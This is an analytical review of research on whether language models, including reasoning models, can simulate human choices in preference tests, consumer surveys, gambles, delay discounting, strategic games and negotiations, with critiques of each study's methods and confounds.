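Designers often run preference tests, in which people pick one of two or more versions of a page, an icon or a slogan and say why. Kuric and colleagues collected 29 such tests that different organizations had run on UXtweak, an online research platform. Together, the tests had 2,073 participants, 78 choice tasks and 190 follow-up questions.

In the main setup, GPT-4.1 received the same images and questions as the participants, along with a population prompt describing the audience's mix of ages, education, personality traits and relevant habits. The model wrote the answers of 20 simulated participants in a single reply, and the researchers merged the replies. This resembles the lists of 20 draws in Jang and colleagues' experiments, except that GPT-4.1 was not given the right proportions.

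The researchers then changed one thing at a time. Two of the changes were to the sampling settings temperature and top-p, which excludes the least likely tokens.

| Setup | Tasks with a significant difference from people |
|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 with a population prompt (main setup) | 44% |
| GPT-5.2 instead of GPT-4.1 | 38% |
| Temperature 0.2 instead of 1 | 41% |
| Top-p 0.2 instead of 1 | 38% |
| No details about the audience | 46% |
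| Single-person prompts | 91% |

Only the switch to single-person prompts made a significant difference, and it made the match far worse. Removing the details about the audience had almost no effect. This suggests that elaborate personas may add little, although some of these personas contained little specific information. Where a test had no particular target group, the researchers filled in the age, education and personality of internet users or people in general.

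GPT-4.1 identified people's favorite design in 53% of tasks, which is probably only a little better than guessing. Its simulated participants chose an average of 2.59 different options per task, so most tasks probably offered two or three designs, and a random pick would have found the favorite around 40% of the time.

### Too even and too concentrated

The population prompt spread choices too evenly, while the single-person prompts concentrated them far too much. Average normalized entropy was 0.86 for human choices, 0.93 with the population prompt and 0.28 with the single-person prompts. In a task with two designs, those values would mean splits of about 72 to 28, 65 to 35 and 95 to 5, respectively. The average Jensen-Shannon distance from the human choices was 0.17 with the population prompt and 0.45 with the single-person prompts.

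The answers show the familiar variance collapse. Nearly all the simulated participants chose the same design, even though the single-person prompts gave each one different details.

The excess evenness, which is less familiar, probably arose because the model composed each population list of 20 to look like a plausible mix of opinions and overestimated how mixed opinion was. If the spread in the lists had come from random sampling, lowering the temperature from 1 to 0.2 should have reduced it, but the entropy stayed at 0.94. Kuric and colleagues found some exceptions, in which people were evenly divided but the model gave every vote to one design.

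An overly even result would make all the options look about equally good to a design team, leaving it free to choose the one it already liked. An overly concentrated result would make a slight preference look unanimous.

### Whether GPT-5.2 was reasoning

Kuric and colleagues describe GPT-5.2 as a reasoning model and GPT-4.1 as a non-reasoning alternative. They found no significant difference between the two on any measure of choice and concluded that chain-of-thought reasoning has minimal impact on the problem, but there are several reasons to doubt this conclusion.

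GPT-5.2 found people's favorite design in 65% of tasks, 12 points more than GPT-4.1. A rough 95% interval for that difference is

$$0.12 \pm 1.96\sqrt{\frac{0.53 \times 0.47}{78} + \frac{0.65 \times 0.35}{78}} = 0.12 \pm 0.15$$

or from −3 to +27 points. The data are compatible with no improvement and also with a very large one. If GPT-5.2 really were 12 points better, a comparison of this size would find a significant difference only about a third of the time.

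That calculation treats the two sets of 78 tasks as independent, as the paper's chi-squared tests do, but both models did the same tasks. A paired test would use only the tasks where one model found the favorite and the other didn't. The percentages correspond to 41 tasks for GPT-4.1 and 51 for GPT-5.2. If the models differed on 20 tasks, GPT-5.2 must have found the favorite in 15 of them and GPT-4.1 in the other 5, which gives p ≈ 0.04. If they differed on 22, the split would be 16 to 6 and p would be just above 0.05. The improvement might therefore be significant in the existing data. However, tasks from the same preference test share an audience, so 78 tasks from 29 tests contain less information than 78 unrelated ones.

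A more basic problem is that GPT-5.2 may not have reasoned at all. The paper's description of its method gives no reasoning setting. According to OpenAI's developer guide, *Using GPT-5.2*, the model's default reasoning effort is "none", and requests that include temperature or top-p settings produce an error at any higher level. Kuric and colleagues changed only one variable per run, so temperature and top-p should both have stayed at 1 when they switched models. If they sent those values, GPT-5.2 can't have been reasoning. If they left them out, it would have reasoned only if they had raised the effort themselves.

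GPT-5.2 is also newer than GPT-4.1 and was trained differently, so even a clear result couldn't have been credited to reasoning alone. And the comparison used only the population prompt, under which answers were already too even. Single-person prompts would have been a better test of whether reasoning narrows sampled answers.

All three authors are affiliated with UXtweak, whose platform helps customers test designs on human participants. The company stands to gain if designers distrust simulated participants. The paper lists the affiliation but declares no relevant interests. Its main finding, that GPT-4.1 poorly predicts which design people prefer, doesn't depend on the disputed comparison and comes from unusually realistic tests. But those tests are confidential, so outside researchers can't repeat the analysis.

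### The reasons behind the choices

Many of the preference tests also asked participants to explain their choice or describe their impressions. Kuric and colleagues scored how closely the simulated replies matched the human ones in vocabulary and meaning, with 1 as a perfect match. The simulated replies scored about 0.25 on vocabulary and 0.70 on meaning. Replies from different GPT setups scored about 0.4 and 0.9 when compared with one another, so changing the model or the prompt had little effect on the content of the explanations.

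Human participants tended to compare the designs, mentioning where an element was placed, what the whole page conveyed, or how it made them feel. GPT more often praised a general quality such as clarity, or a single element, even when that element was the same in every version. Many of its replies paired a generic strength with an unrelated weakness, as in "Visibility is great, but makes me hesitant to recommend". Some praised purely decorative elements for helping with a task the model had invented.

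Unlike real users, the simulated participants also never complained that they disliked every option, that a word was unfamiliar, or that they wouldn't want to share the information a page asked for. A company testing a sign-up form would probably want to hear those complaints.

This resembles the concept echoing that Pandey and Jajoo found with sunscreens. In the design study, the model's explanations differed from the human ones whether or not it had picked the right design, so a correct first choice was not evidence that the model understood why people liked the design.

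The model answered the follow-up questions after choosing, so its explanations can't have influenced the choices. They are still some evidence of what a chain of thought might contain if the model wrote one first. GPT-5.2's explanations were no better than GPT-4.1's, and the paper reports that they covered a narrower range of ideas. On the multiple-choice follow-up questions, GPT-5.2 put fewer options in the right order (35% against 48%, p = 0.039). That was the only significant difference between the setups on those questions, and with so many comparisons, one result at that level could easily be chance.

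### Noodles under twelve promotions

Moon and colleagues used survey data that their research group had collected in Korea in 2010 and never released, so the models are unlikely to have seen the answers in training. The 52 respondents were all in their twenties, and 35 were men. Each imagined a weekly trip to the supermarket and considered three brands of instant noodles. One brand at a time was on promotion, with a 35% coupon, an extra pack for every two bought, a free gift or a prize draw, for a total of 12 promotions. Respondents said whether they would buy noodles, which brand, and how many packs.

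Ten models each answered five times for each of the 52 people under each promotion, giving 3,120 answers per model for each version of the prompt. The table compares the best model on each question with the pooled baseline, which ignores the promotions. Lower values are better.

| Question | Measure | Best model | Pooled baseline |
|---|---|---|---|
| Buy or not | Jensen-Shannon divergence | 0.003 (Gemini 2.5 Pro) | 0.001 |
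| Which brand | Jensen-Shannon divergence | 0.014 (Qwen2.5-VL-72B) | 0.074 |
| How many packs | Wasserstein distance | 1.467 packs (Gemini 2.5 Pro) | 0.641 packs |

The first question was nearly useless as a test because the answers varied so little. Four models predicted a purchase every time, and their average error was only 0.048, so people bought noodles about 95% of the time, and no model could have beaten the baseline by much.

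The models did well on brands. Five of the ten beat the baseline, and the best model's choices correlated at 0.957 with people's across brands and promotions. But the prompt told the model each person's brand preferences, such as 50% for Shin Ramyun, 30% for Samyang and 20% for Jin. A simple rule that started from those shares and added a fixed bonus for the promoted brand might have done about as well. Without that comparison, it's hard to know how much the language model contributed.

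The number of packs was the hardest question because people's answers varied so much. A predictor that gave the exact human average for every person in each promotion would still be 2.665 packs from the human distribution. Eight of the ten models did better than that, but none came close to the baseline. Qwen3-VL-8B had the most accurate averages of any model, off by 0.726 packs, but its distributions were 1.810 packs from the human ones. A researcher who checked only the averages would have chosen it over Gemini, whose distributions were closer.

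### What the noodle study called reasoning

Moon and colleagues also varied the prompt, and reported the average correlation with human answers and the average Jensen-Shannon divergence for each version.

| Prompt | Correlation | Divergence |
|---|---|---|
| No reasoning | 0.759 | 0.264 |
| Free reasoning | 0.722 | 0.286 |
| Guided reasoning | 0.692 | 0.290 |
| Persona as labeled fields (JSON) | 0.800 | 0.237 |
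| Persona as ordinary text | 0.720 | 0.283 |

Both measures got worse as the reasoning became more structured. The researchers suggest that a reasoning trace commits the model to one justification, which narrows the range of its answers. They recommend asking the model for a direct answer when the aim is to reproduce the variety in human answers.

That explanation doesn't fit the procedure well. In the reasoning versions, before the model saw any promotion, it wrote background assumptions about the respondent, such as how much freedom the person had over spending or why they shopped. The researchers told it not to reach a conclusion about brand or quantity. They then pasted this background into the prompts for all 12 promotions, and the model had to reply with two numbers. It therefore couldn't write out any deliberation about the choice itself, and the background it had written didn't justify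 any choice.

The experiment tested whether it helps to have a model elaborate a persona before using it, and apparently it doesn't. The invented background may add stereotypes, or it may reduce the influence of the real facts about the person and the promotion. Adding an equally long but neutral passage instead would have helped separate these explanations. Both the correlation and the fit of the distributions fell. The lower correlation means the answers followed the promotions less closely, which a narrower spread of answers alone would not necessarily cause.

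In the tables published by Moon and colleagues, switching the persona from text to labeled fields improved the correlation by 0.080 and the divergence by 0.046, while guided reasoning worsened them by 0.067 and 0.026 compared with no reasoning. The persona format therefore had a larger effect than guided reasoning, although the paper's text describes the gap between no reasoning and guided reasoning as the largest effect of any change to the prompt. Moon and colleagues also describe the two persona formats as containing identical information, but in their published example only the labeled version gives the person's occupation and household size. Some of the benefit of labeled fields may have come from these extra facts.

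The overall divergence also varies with how the results are grouped. It is 0.260 when grouped by persona format, 0.280 by reasoning and 0.277 by whether the prompt used images. These figures would be the same if every combination of settings had counted equally, so some combinations must be missing or carry more weight. If the runs with labeled personas were mostly runs without reasoning, part of the apparent harm from reasoning would really be a benefit of the persona format.

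The correlations for the individual models average about 0.35 over the three kinds of answer, roughly half the level in the reasoning comparison, so it's also unclear what the higher figures average. The paper gives no confidence intervals for the reasoning comparison, and the difference in divergence between free and guided reasoning is only 0.004. There is reasonable evidence that reasoning prompts did some harm, but only weak evidence that more structure does more harm.

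### Models that reason without a request

The label "no reasoning" refers to the prompt. Some models may have reasoned anyway, because Moon and colleagues ran the commercial models at their providers' default settings, and some of those models reason by default.

- Gemini 2.5 Pro always reasons. Google's *Gemini thinking*, a page of developer documentation, lists no way to turn this off.
- GPT-5-nano reasons at medium effort unless the user chooses another level, according to OpenAI's *GPT-5 New Params and Tools*.
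- GPT-5.2 answers directly by default, as in the design study.

The other seven models, GPT-4.1-nano and six open models from the Qwen and Llama families, answer directly. So for at least two of the ten models, the "no reasoning" results probably include built-in reasoning about the choice, and the reasoning prompts only added a background profile.

Even this is uncertain, because the researchers limited each final answer to 32 tokens, enough for two numbers. For OpenAI's reasoning models, such a limit includes the hidden reasoning, so a model can reach the limit before producing any visible answer, according to OpenAI documentation quoted in the forum thread *What is going on with the GPT-5 API?*. Google's minimum reasoning budget for Gemini 2.5 Pro is 128 tokens, four times the study's limit. Since both models returned answers, the limit or the reasoning settings must have worked differently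 from the paper's description.

Gemini 2.5 Pro did best on two of the three questions but came seventh of ten on brand choice, behind several small open models that answer directly. GPT-5-nano was near the middle on all three. Two reasoning models of very different sizes are not enough to show whether built-in reasoning helps.

### Home heating and the value of past choices

The most favorable result for a reasoning model comes from *Can Large Language Models Simulate Human Responses?* (Wang, Pawlak and Sivakumar, 2025), which used a British survey of 561 households. Each respondent made six choices in each of three experiments. The first asked them to choose a replacement for a broken gas boiler: a new gas boiler, a boiler that can also burn hydrogen, or a heat pump. The second offered no retrofit, a minor one or a major one. The third offered full ownership of a heating system, shared ownership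 or a service contract. The costs and other features changed from one choice to the next.

People's answers in such surveys can be hard to predict from the numbers. In one of the study's example prompts, a gas boiler and a hydrogen-ready boiler each cost £1,900 to install, but the gas boiler costs £3,600 a year to run and the hydrogen-ready boiler costs £6,600. The respondent chose the hydrogen-ready boiler, perhaps because it emits less carbon dioxide.

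The models had to predict each person's sixth choice. Depending on the prompt, they received the person's first five choices, demographic details, statements about their values and habits, or some combination of these. The researchers compared DeepSeek-R1 with three models that answer directly: GPT-3.5, Llama 3.1 and a Mistral model.

The table gives the share of correct individual predictions and the total variation distance between predicted and real choices, both averaged over the three experiments. The distances come from the study's published counts.

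| Model | Correct, without past choices | Correct, with past choices | Distance, without past choices | Distance, with past choices |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 | 42% | 48% | 0.27 | 0.20 |
| Mistral | 41% | 50% | 0.23 | 0.29 |
| GPT-3.5 | 37% | 50% | 0.39 | 0.31 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 47% | 77% | 0.40 | 0.10 |

When given past choices, R1 did far better on both measures. It also beat a mixed logit model, which was right 60% of the time. Mixed logit is a standard statistical model of choice that accounts for differences in how people weigh costs and features.

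Without past choices, R1's advantage mostly disappeared. It was right 47% of the time, with or without demographic details, while always predicting the most common answer would have been right 43% of the time. In the retrofit experiment, R1 predicted a minor retrofit for 556 of the 561 households, which is almost the same as following that rule. The overall shares it predicted were further from the real ones than those of any other model.

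All four models underestimated how many people would keep what they had. About 31% of the respondents chose another gas boiler. When not given respondents' past choices, R1 predicted this for six households and GPT-3.5 for none. Similarly, 42% of the respondents wanted no retrofit, but R1 predicted this for five households. Wang, Pawlak and Sivakumar suggest that training pushes models towards socially desirable answers. GPT-3.5 showed the same bias without reasoning, so the bias isn't good evidence that reasoning makes simulated people too sensible. Adding past choices largely corrected the bias in R1, which then predicted 121 gas boilers compared with the real 173, but not in GPT-3.5, which predicted two.

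Reasoning plausibly helped R1 make use of past choices. Five earlier decisions may reveal that a household always minimizes its monthly bill, or never pays more than £5,000 up front, and working out such a rule is more like solving a puzzle than guessing a taste. But if most people picked the same kind of option nearly every time, a simple program that repeated each person's most frequent choice could also score well, and the study doesn't include that comparison.

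It also can't show that reasoning training caused the difference, because R1 is a much newer and more capable model than GPT-3.5, and the researchers chose Llama and Mistral models small enough to run on their own computers. DeepSeek-V3 would have been a far better comparison, since it shares R1's base model and scored almost as well on SimBench.

### Fifty words of explanation

The heating study also directly tests the effect of having a model write out its reasoning. In most versions of the prompt, the model had to explain its choice in fewer than 50 words before giving it. One version removed this requirement and kept everything else, including past choices, demographics and statements. The researchers didn't try this version on R1, which reasons even without being asked.

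| Model | Correct, no explanation | Correct, explanation first | Distance, no explanation | Distance, explanation first |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 | 38% | 38% | 0.34 | 0.25 |
| Mistral | 44% | 44% | 0.31 | 0.28 |
| GPT-3.5 | 38% | 47% | 0.25 | 0.33 |

Explaining before answering made GPT-3.5 predict individuals more accurately but match the overall shares less well. In the other two models, it left individual accuracy unchanged and brought the shares somewhat closer. GPT-3.5's entire gain in individual accuracy came from the ownership experiment, where accuracy rose from 30% to 58%. In the other two experiments, it changed by no more than two points. Because the gain appeared in only one model and one experiment, it is weak support for a general claim.

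Adding more text to the prompt often lowered accuracy. When demographics and statements were added to the past choices, R1's accuracy fell from 77% to 72% and Llama's from 48% to 38%. The models also had to list any information they had ignored. GPT-3.5 listed the past choices in 474 of 561 boiler decisions, even though these were the most useful facts it had. R1 more often listed minor details, such as the number of maintenance visits. These lists may not accurately reflect what the models ignored, but they are consistent with the accuracy figures. They also suggest another explanation for the noodle study's results, which is that a long background profile could have harmed the simulation just by drawing attention away from the respondent's stated preferences.

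### What each comparison isolates

The four comparisons differ in how much they changed besides reasoning.

| Comparison | What the researchers changed | What else could explain the result |
|---|---|---|
| Designs: GPT-4.1 and GPT-5.2 | The model, with reasoning probably off in both | Age, size and training of the models; too few tasks |
| Noodles: with and without reasoning prompts | A background profile in the prompt | Longer prompts; an uneven mix of settings; built-in reasoning in some models |
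| Heating: with and without an explanation | Up to 50 words before the answer | Very little, but the models are old and the effect is inconsistent |
| Heating: DeepSeek-R1 and three direct models | The model | Age, size and training of the models |

The test of short explanations best isolates the effect of reasoning, and it showed no consistent effect. R1's lead is by far the largest difference, but one of the hardest to attribute to reasoning. No comparison varied the reasoning budget of a single model, which would have avoided most of these problems.

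GPT-5.2 would make that experiment easy because OpenAI offers five levels of reasoning effort, from none to extra high. Researchers could run the same 78 design tasks at the lowest and highest levels, with both population and single-person prompts. They could also run the heating survey at both levels, with and without past choices. If reasoning helps mainly by finding patterns in a person's earlier decisions, more reasoning should improve predictions when the model has those decisions and do little when it has only demographics.

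## Experiments on risk, delay and strategic choices

Researchers can often calculate which of two gambles pays more on average, but not which noodles a shopper should like. Psychologists and economists have also recorded how people's choices differ from the calculated answers. If reasoning makes simulated people too rational, their choices in these tasks should be consistently closer to the calculated answers than real people's choices are.

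### A good bet that most people refuse

Suppose someone can have $30 for certain or an 80% chance of $40. The gamble's expected value, its average payoff over many tries, is $32 (0.8 × $40), but most people would probably take the $30. According to the classic research summarized in *Large Language Models Assume People Are More Rational Than We Really Are* (Liu, Geng and colleagues, 2025), people tend to avoid risk when a gain is likely and seek it when a gain is unlikely, and the pattern reverses for losses.

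Prospect theory, the best-known account of this behavior, replaces the amount $x$ and the probability $p$ with subjective versions. One common form for gains is

$$V = w(p)\,x^{\rho}, \qquad w(p) = e^{-(-\ln p)^{\alpha}}$$

With the illustrative values $\rho = 0.88$ and $\alpha = 0.65$, an 80% chance counts as 69%. The gamble is then worth 17.6 and the certain $30 is worth 19.9, so the person takes the $30. A 5% chance counts as 13%, so the person prefers a 5% chance of $100 to a certain $6, even though the expected value of that chance is $5.

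If 70 out of 100 people take the $30, a model that always chooses the option with the higher expected value, and so never takes the $30, has a total variation distance of 0.70 from them. A model that chose by coin flip would have a distance of 0.20.

### Predicting other people's gambles

Liu and colleagues tested five models on 9,831 such problems from Choices13k, the collection of gambles that SimBench also uses. At least 15 people had answered each problem. In the main task, the models predicted which gamble a person would choose, either directly or after being told to think step by step.

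People's choices correlated with expected value at 0.48. GPT-4o's predictions of those choices correlated with it at 0.28 when the model answered directly and at 0.94 when it wrote out steps first. Writing out steps therefore changed its predictions from less rational than people's choices to far more rational. The squared errors published with these correlations imply that most people chose against expected value in about 26% of the problems, but GPT-4o predicted this in only about 3% when it wrote out steps.

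GPT-4o's correlation with the share of people choosing each gamble still rose, from 0.47 to 0.62, because expected value is a fairly good guide to what people do. But calculating expected value alone would have given nearly the same answers, so most of that agreement required no knowledge of people.

The researchers sampled three models many times when testing direct answers. For these models, written steps raised the correlation but also increased the average squared error, from 0.137 to 0.160 for GPT-4-Turbo and from 0.114 to 0.163 for Llama 3 70B. The three models' direct answers had varied from one sample to the next. In a check of 1,000 problems, the answers after written steps didn't vary at all, presumably because every chain of thought contained the same calculation.

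Direct predictions weren't human-like either. Liu and colleagues fitted 18 theories of choice to those made by GPT-4-Turbo. The best fit was a mixture in which the model usually treated the probabilities correctly but sometimes ignored them, which isn't an error people usually make.

Two details of the prompt may have exaggerated the effect. The prompt described the person as choosing "with the goal of maximizing the amount of dollars received", which encourages calculation. It also said that the person would receive 10% of any winnings as a bonus and lose nothing if the result was negative. Under that rule, an even chance of winning or losing $20 pays an average bonus of $1, while a certain $5 pays 50 cents. But the study's measure of rationality uses the listed amounts, so it rates the certain $5 as the better choice.

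The description of the chooser also affected the predictions. In a smaller follow-up, GPT-4o predicted the choices of men and women of various ages, and of a monkey. When it wrote out its steps, its predictions for the monkey were closer to real human choices (a correlation of 0.63) than its predictions for the people (0.53 to 0.55). The model could evidently predict less rational choices, but the human descriptions didn't lead it to.

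### "Thinking" models and the rules of rational choice

The same tendency appears in models with built-in reasoning. In *Sparks of Rationality*, Tak, Banayeeanzade and colleagues (2026) tested several model families and sizes on four rules of consistent choice, such as transitivity (anyone who prefers A to B and B to C should prefer A to C). Models followed the rules more often with thinking turned on. The researchers considered models without thinking too inconsistent to analyze their preferences further.

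Most of the detailed results come from one small model, Qwen3-4B. The researchers described its choices between a certain amount $S$ and a chance $p$ of a gain $G$ with the formula

$$P(\text{gamble}) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(\tau (pG - S) + b)}}$$

The parameter $\tau$ measures how strongly the choice depends on the difference in expected value. With $b = 0$ and a gamble worth $5 more than the certain amount, a $\tau$ of 0.1 per dollar gives a 62% chance of gambling, and a $\tau$ of 2 gives more than 99.9%. Qwen3's curve was close to a step, so almost everyone in a simulated population would switch to the gamble as soon as its expected value was higher. The model also weighted probabilities almost exactly as stated and showed little of the usual human tendency to weigh losses more heavily than gains.

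Some of Qwen3's other choices were neither rational nor human-like. People usually ask more for an object they own than they would pay to get it, but Qwen3's selling prices were lower than its buying prices. It also required less compensation for longer delays than for shorter ones. The larger Qwen3-8B didn't make the error about delays, so the smaller model's size may have caused it.

Tak and colleagues then tried to induce emotions in the models with prompts describing fear and anger. Studies of people generally find that fear reduces risk-taking and anger increases it. The prompts shifted Qwen3's choices in the same directions, but much too far. It almost never gambled when prompted with fear, however good the odds, and it gambled more when prompted with anger, even when the expected value was against it. In the paper's illustration, a model reasons that a 10% chance of $100 is worth more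 than a certain $5, but declines the gamble because the user wants it to show fear.

The researchers also added a pattern associated with each emotion directly to the model's internal activity. This produced more gradual changes that still depended on the payoff, as they do in people, but the effects were smaller and less reliable. The researchers compared the model's choices with published findings, not with people who did the same tasks, so the results can show whether an emotion moved choices in the same direction as in people, but not how close the resulting shares were to human ones.

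### Waiting for a larger reward

Goli and Singh (2023), in *Can LLMs Capture Human Preferences?*, found that a model's choices were closer to people's when it wrote out its reasoning steps. They asked GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, in 22 languages, to choose between 1,000 tokens in a month and a larger number later, and varied the delay and the interest rate.

GPT-3.5 chose the later reward 22% of the time, regardless of the interest rate. GPT-4 responded to the rate but chose the later reward only 16% of the time. When prompted to think step by step and explain its decision, GPT-4 chose the later reward 34.5% of the time.

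The researchers converted GPT-4's choices into a yearly discount rate $\delta$, which reduces the present value of a reward $r$ that arrives $d$ months later to

$$\frac{r}{(1+\delta)^{d/12}}$$

The cited human studies all found annual discount rates below 100%. GPT-4's rates were roughly 170% to 220% when it answered directly and 120% to 150% when it wrote out steps. Suppose someone can have 1,000 tokens now or 2,250 tokens two years later. At 28%, the rate a Danish study found for people, the later reward is worth 1,373 tokens now, so the person waits. It is worth only 287 tokens at 180% and 425 at 130%, so GPT-4 would usually take the 1,000 tokens with or without written steps.

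Writing out its reasoning moved GPT-4 towards the more profitable choice, just as it moved GPT-4o towards maximising expected value. This brought GPT-4's choices closer to people's because it had started out much less patient than they were. Explaining a decision can also change what people choose, as Goli and Singh point out, so it would have been fairer to compare the model with people who had to give reasons before choosing.

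When *Marketing Science* published the study, Goli warned that replacing human respondents with models could mislead researchers, according to INFORMS's *New Research Provides Insights on How Generative AI Can Mimic Human Responses* (2024). He and Singh recommended using the models' written reasons to find hypotheses to test on people. For example, GPT-4 mentioned risk and uncertainty more often in its reasons as the delay grew.

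### Games against other players

In a strategic game, the best choice depends on what the other players do. In one such game, called the beauty contest, everyone picks a number from 0 to 100, and whoever comes closest to two-thirds of the average wins. If the others average 50, the best guess is 33. If they all work that out and guess 33, the best guess is 22, and repeating the reasoning leads to 15 and eventually to 0. *LLM Agents as Static Level-k Players in Behavioural Games* (Teo, 2026) reports, in a review of earlier work, that people's first guesses average about 37, while frontier models in one experiment guessed about 18. The models' guesses correspond to two or three steps of this reasoning, compared with about one for people.

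Teo's own experiments used Qwen2.5 models in a public goods game. Four players each receive 20 tokens per round and decide how many to put in a shared pot, which returns 0.4 tokens to every player for each token in it. Contributors lose 0.6 tokens for each token they put in, but the group as a whole gains. People typically start by contributing about half their tokens and then give less each round. The models' contributions stayed flat or rose. Teo didn't vary reasoning, but the result shows that a model can match people's initial contributions without reproducing how they respond to one another.

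Researchers use *calculated greed* to describe a pattern in which people who deliberate give less than people who decide quickly. *Spontaneous Giving and Calculated Greed in Language Models* (2025) reports the same difference between two OpenAI models. The reasoning model o1 cooperated less than GPT-4o and was less willing to punish players who didn't cooperate. Groups that included o1 also earned less over repeated rounds. GPT-4o may have been more generous than people are, so o1's lower rate of cooperation doesn't necessarily make it a worse simulation.

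A larger study, *Large language models converge on competitive rationality but diverge on cooperation* (Affonso, 2026), suggests that reasoning itself may matter little. It tested 25 models on 38 games, and cooperation ranged from 1.5% for GPT-5 Nano to 71.5% for Claude Opus 4.6. But Gemini 2.5 Flash cooperated 28.5% of the time in its standard version and 26.5% in its thinking version, and the two versions of Claude Haiku 4.5 cooperated 39.3% and 39.8% of the time. Which company made a model was a better predictor of its cooperation than whether it reasoned.

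The human cooperation rate that Affonso gives, about 37%, comes from prisoner's dilemmas played once, while the models mostly played ten rounds. In that game each player does better by defecting, whatever the other does, but both do better if both cooperate than if both defect. The last round offers a closer comparison because no one can punish a defector afterwards. People cooperate in that round about 10% to 20% of the time. Claude Opus 4.6 cooperated far more often, 57% of the time, while Gemini 3 Pro always defected, as a player maximizing its own payoff would.

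### Negotiations that end without a deal

The April 2026 paper *When Reasoning Models Hurt Behavioral Simulation* made the strongest claim that reasoning damages simulations. It argued that reasoning can turn models into "better solvers and worse simulators" because they look for the best move instead of behaving like ordinary negotiators. A later revision of the paper makes a weaker claim.

In the revision of *Diversity Without Fidelity*, Andric (2026) had five agents negotiate a regulation for up to 15 turns. The first two settings concerned limits on trading by banks, with the industry divided in the first and united in the second. The third concerned power cuts in an electricity emergency. On each turn, one agent supported, opposed, conceded, made a counteroffer or left. If the agents hadn't settled by the end, a public authority decided.

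The agents answered directly, used the model's built-in reasoning, or, without it, kept a private notebook of concessions and open issues. The table shows how many of the 45 runs for each entry ended in agreement.

| Model | Direct | Built-in reasoning | Notebook |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite | 0 | 0 | 43 |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 0 | 0 | 41 |
| GPT-4.1 | 1 | Not available | 32 |
| GPT-5.2 | 0 | 0 | 25 |

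Reasoning can't have caused the lack of agreement, because the same models also failed to agree without it. Raising Gemini's reasoning effort produced no agreements in 90 runs. DeepSeek's agents still agreed in 12 of 15 runs of the first setting when they had both reasoning and the notebook. Andric also didn't measure whether reasoning made the models better at negotiating, so the "better solvers" half of the original claim is untested here.

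Reasoning changed how the agents negotiated. In the electricity setting, DeepSeek's reasoning agents made concessions in 14 of the 15 runs, and every run took a different course, but none ended in a deal. A researcher who looked only at the variety of moves would have thought the simulation had improved. GPT-5.2 with reasoning made a counteroffer on every turn of every run.

The study has no matched human data. Andric compares the outcomes with published rates from other kinds of bargaining and argues that no known human setting always ends the same way. That is a reasonable objection to 135 failures in 135 runs, but it doesn't establish how often people would agree in these negotiations. In the United States, negotiated rulemaking reaches full consensus about a third of the time, according to one of the published rates. That is closer to the 0% with reasoning than to the 78% with the notebook,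 although the study defines agreement more loosely than full consensus.

Andric also ran simple scripted negotiators through the first setting. Those that conceded as time ran out reached agreement in 14 of 15 runs, while those that never conceded never did. So agreement was possible, but people who expected the authority to favor them might also have refused to concede.

### When reasoning should improve the match

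Reasoning should help models simulate people on tasks where people also calculate. In *Reasoning under uncertainty in humans and language models*, Guiomar, Torre and colleagues (2026) gave 46 people and a range of models a game with four buttons. One button is biased and shows red 90% of the time, while the others show red 50% of the time. After 2 to 15 presses, the player must name the biased button. If the first press of a button shows red, the probability that it is the biased one rises from 25% to 0.9/(0.9 + 3 × 0.5), or 37.5%. A second red from the same button raises it to 52%.

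People found the biased button about 61% of the time, compared with 67.8% for a perfect strategy. On average across eight models, raising reasoning effort reduced the loss in success rate from wrong conclusions by 10.9 percentage points and the loss from poor choices of which button to press by 3.0 points. It also made the models weigh evidence more like people do. Some models then drew better conclusions than people did, so even in this task, more reasoning could eventually make models less like people.

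People also assume that others choose rationally. In a second experiment, Liu and colleagues used 47 decisions that people had ranked by how strongly each suggested that someone liked a particular candy. Having GPT-4o write out its reasoning step by step raised the correlation between its ranking and people's from 0.65 to 0.97. People's assumption that others are rational may also explain why overly rational simulations can look convincing to readers.

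Reasoning should also help when the model has to forecast people's choices instead of choosing in their place. In the beauty contest, a player who expects an average guess of 37 should guess about 25 to win, but the right forecast of the average is still 37. For the gambles, Liu and colleagues compared asking models to predict one person's choice, to estimate the share of people choosing each gamble, and to choose for themselves. The table shows GPT-4-Turbo's results because the published figures for GPT-4o's direct estimates of the shares duplicate another model's.

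| Task | Correlation with people: direct → steps | Squared error: direct → steps |
|---|---|---|
| Predict one person's choice | 0.58 → 0.63 | 0.137 → 0.160 |
| Choose for itself | 0.57 → 0.61 | 0.141 → 0.164 |
| State the shares | 0.48 → 0.63 | 0.195 → 0.120 |

Written steps reduced the error only when the model stated the shares, and that combination gave the smallest error of the six. This fits the SimBench results, in which reasoning improved stated distributions for the same collection of gambles. Unlike a single choice, a forecast can allow for people who don't calculate. Asking for a forecast reduced the excess rationality but didn't remove it, as GPT-4-Turbo's stated shares still correlated with expected value at 0.85, compared with 0.48 for humans. Llama 3 70B's stated shares became less accurate with written steps.

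## Agreement with individual people and with the links between their answers

A simulated survey can match the real totals for every question even if none of its simulated people resembles a real person. Suppose 100 people say whether they want higher taxes and whether they want more public spending, and 50 say yes to each. The table shows how many people gave each pair of answers in this survey and in a simulation with the same totals.

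| Taxes, spending | People | Simulation |
|---|---|---|
| Yes, yes | 40 | 10 |
| Yes, no | 10 | 40 |
| No, yes | 10 | 40 |
| No, no | 40 | 10 |

With the four counts in each column labeled $a$, $b$, $c$ and $d$ from top to bottom, the correlation between the two answers is

$$\phi = \frac{ad - bc}{\sqrt{(a+b)(c+d)(a+c)(b+d)}}$$

The correlation between the two answers is 0.6 for the people and −0.6 for the simulation. The total variation distance between the survey and the simulation is 0 on each question separately, but 0.60 on the pairs of answers. A party looking for voters who want both higher taxes and more spending would find 40 of them in the survey and 10 in the simulation.

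A simulation that gets these links right can still be wrong about individuals. If a researcher shuffled the completed questionnaires among the simulated people, every total and correlation would stay the same, but each person would have somebody else's answers. Individual answers and the links between answers therefore need separate tests.

### Choosing between two lives

The most favorable result on individual choices comes from *Revealing Life Preferences Through LLMs* (Abdel Haq, Chandra and colleagues, 2026), in which GPT-5.4 predicted a person's preference between two lives more accurately than another person's choice did.

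Each life was a story of three to five paragraphs about someone's family, friends, work, hobbies, income and death. A research assistant had written 28 of them by November 2022. The researchers paired stories about people of the same sex and randomly varied the details. The age at death ranged from 60 to 90, and income ranged from two-thirds to four-thirds of a typical figure for the person's occupation. Some stories included a sentence about hardship at work or about good health before the final illness.

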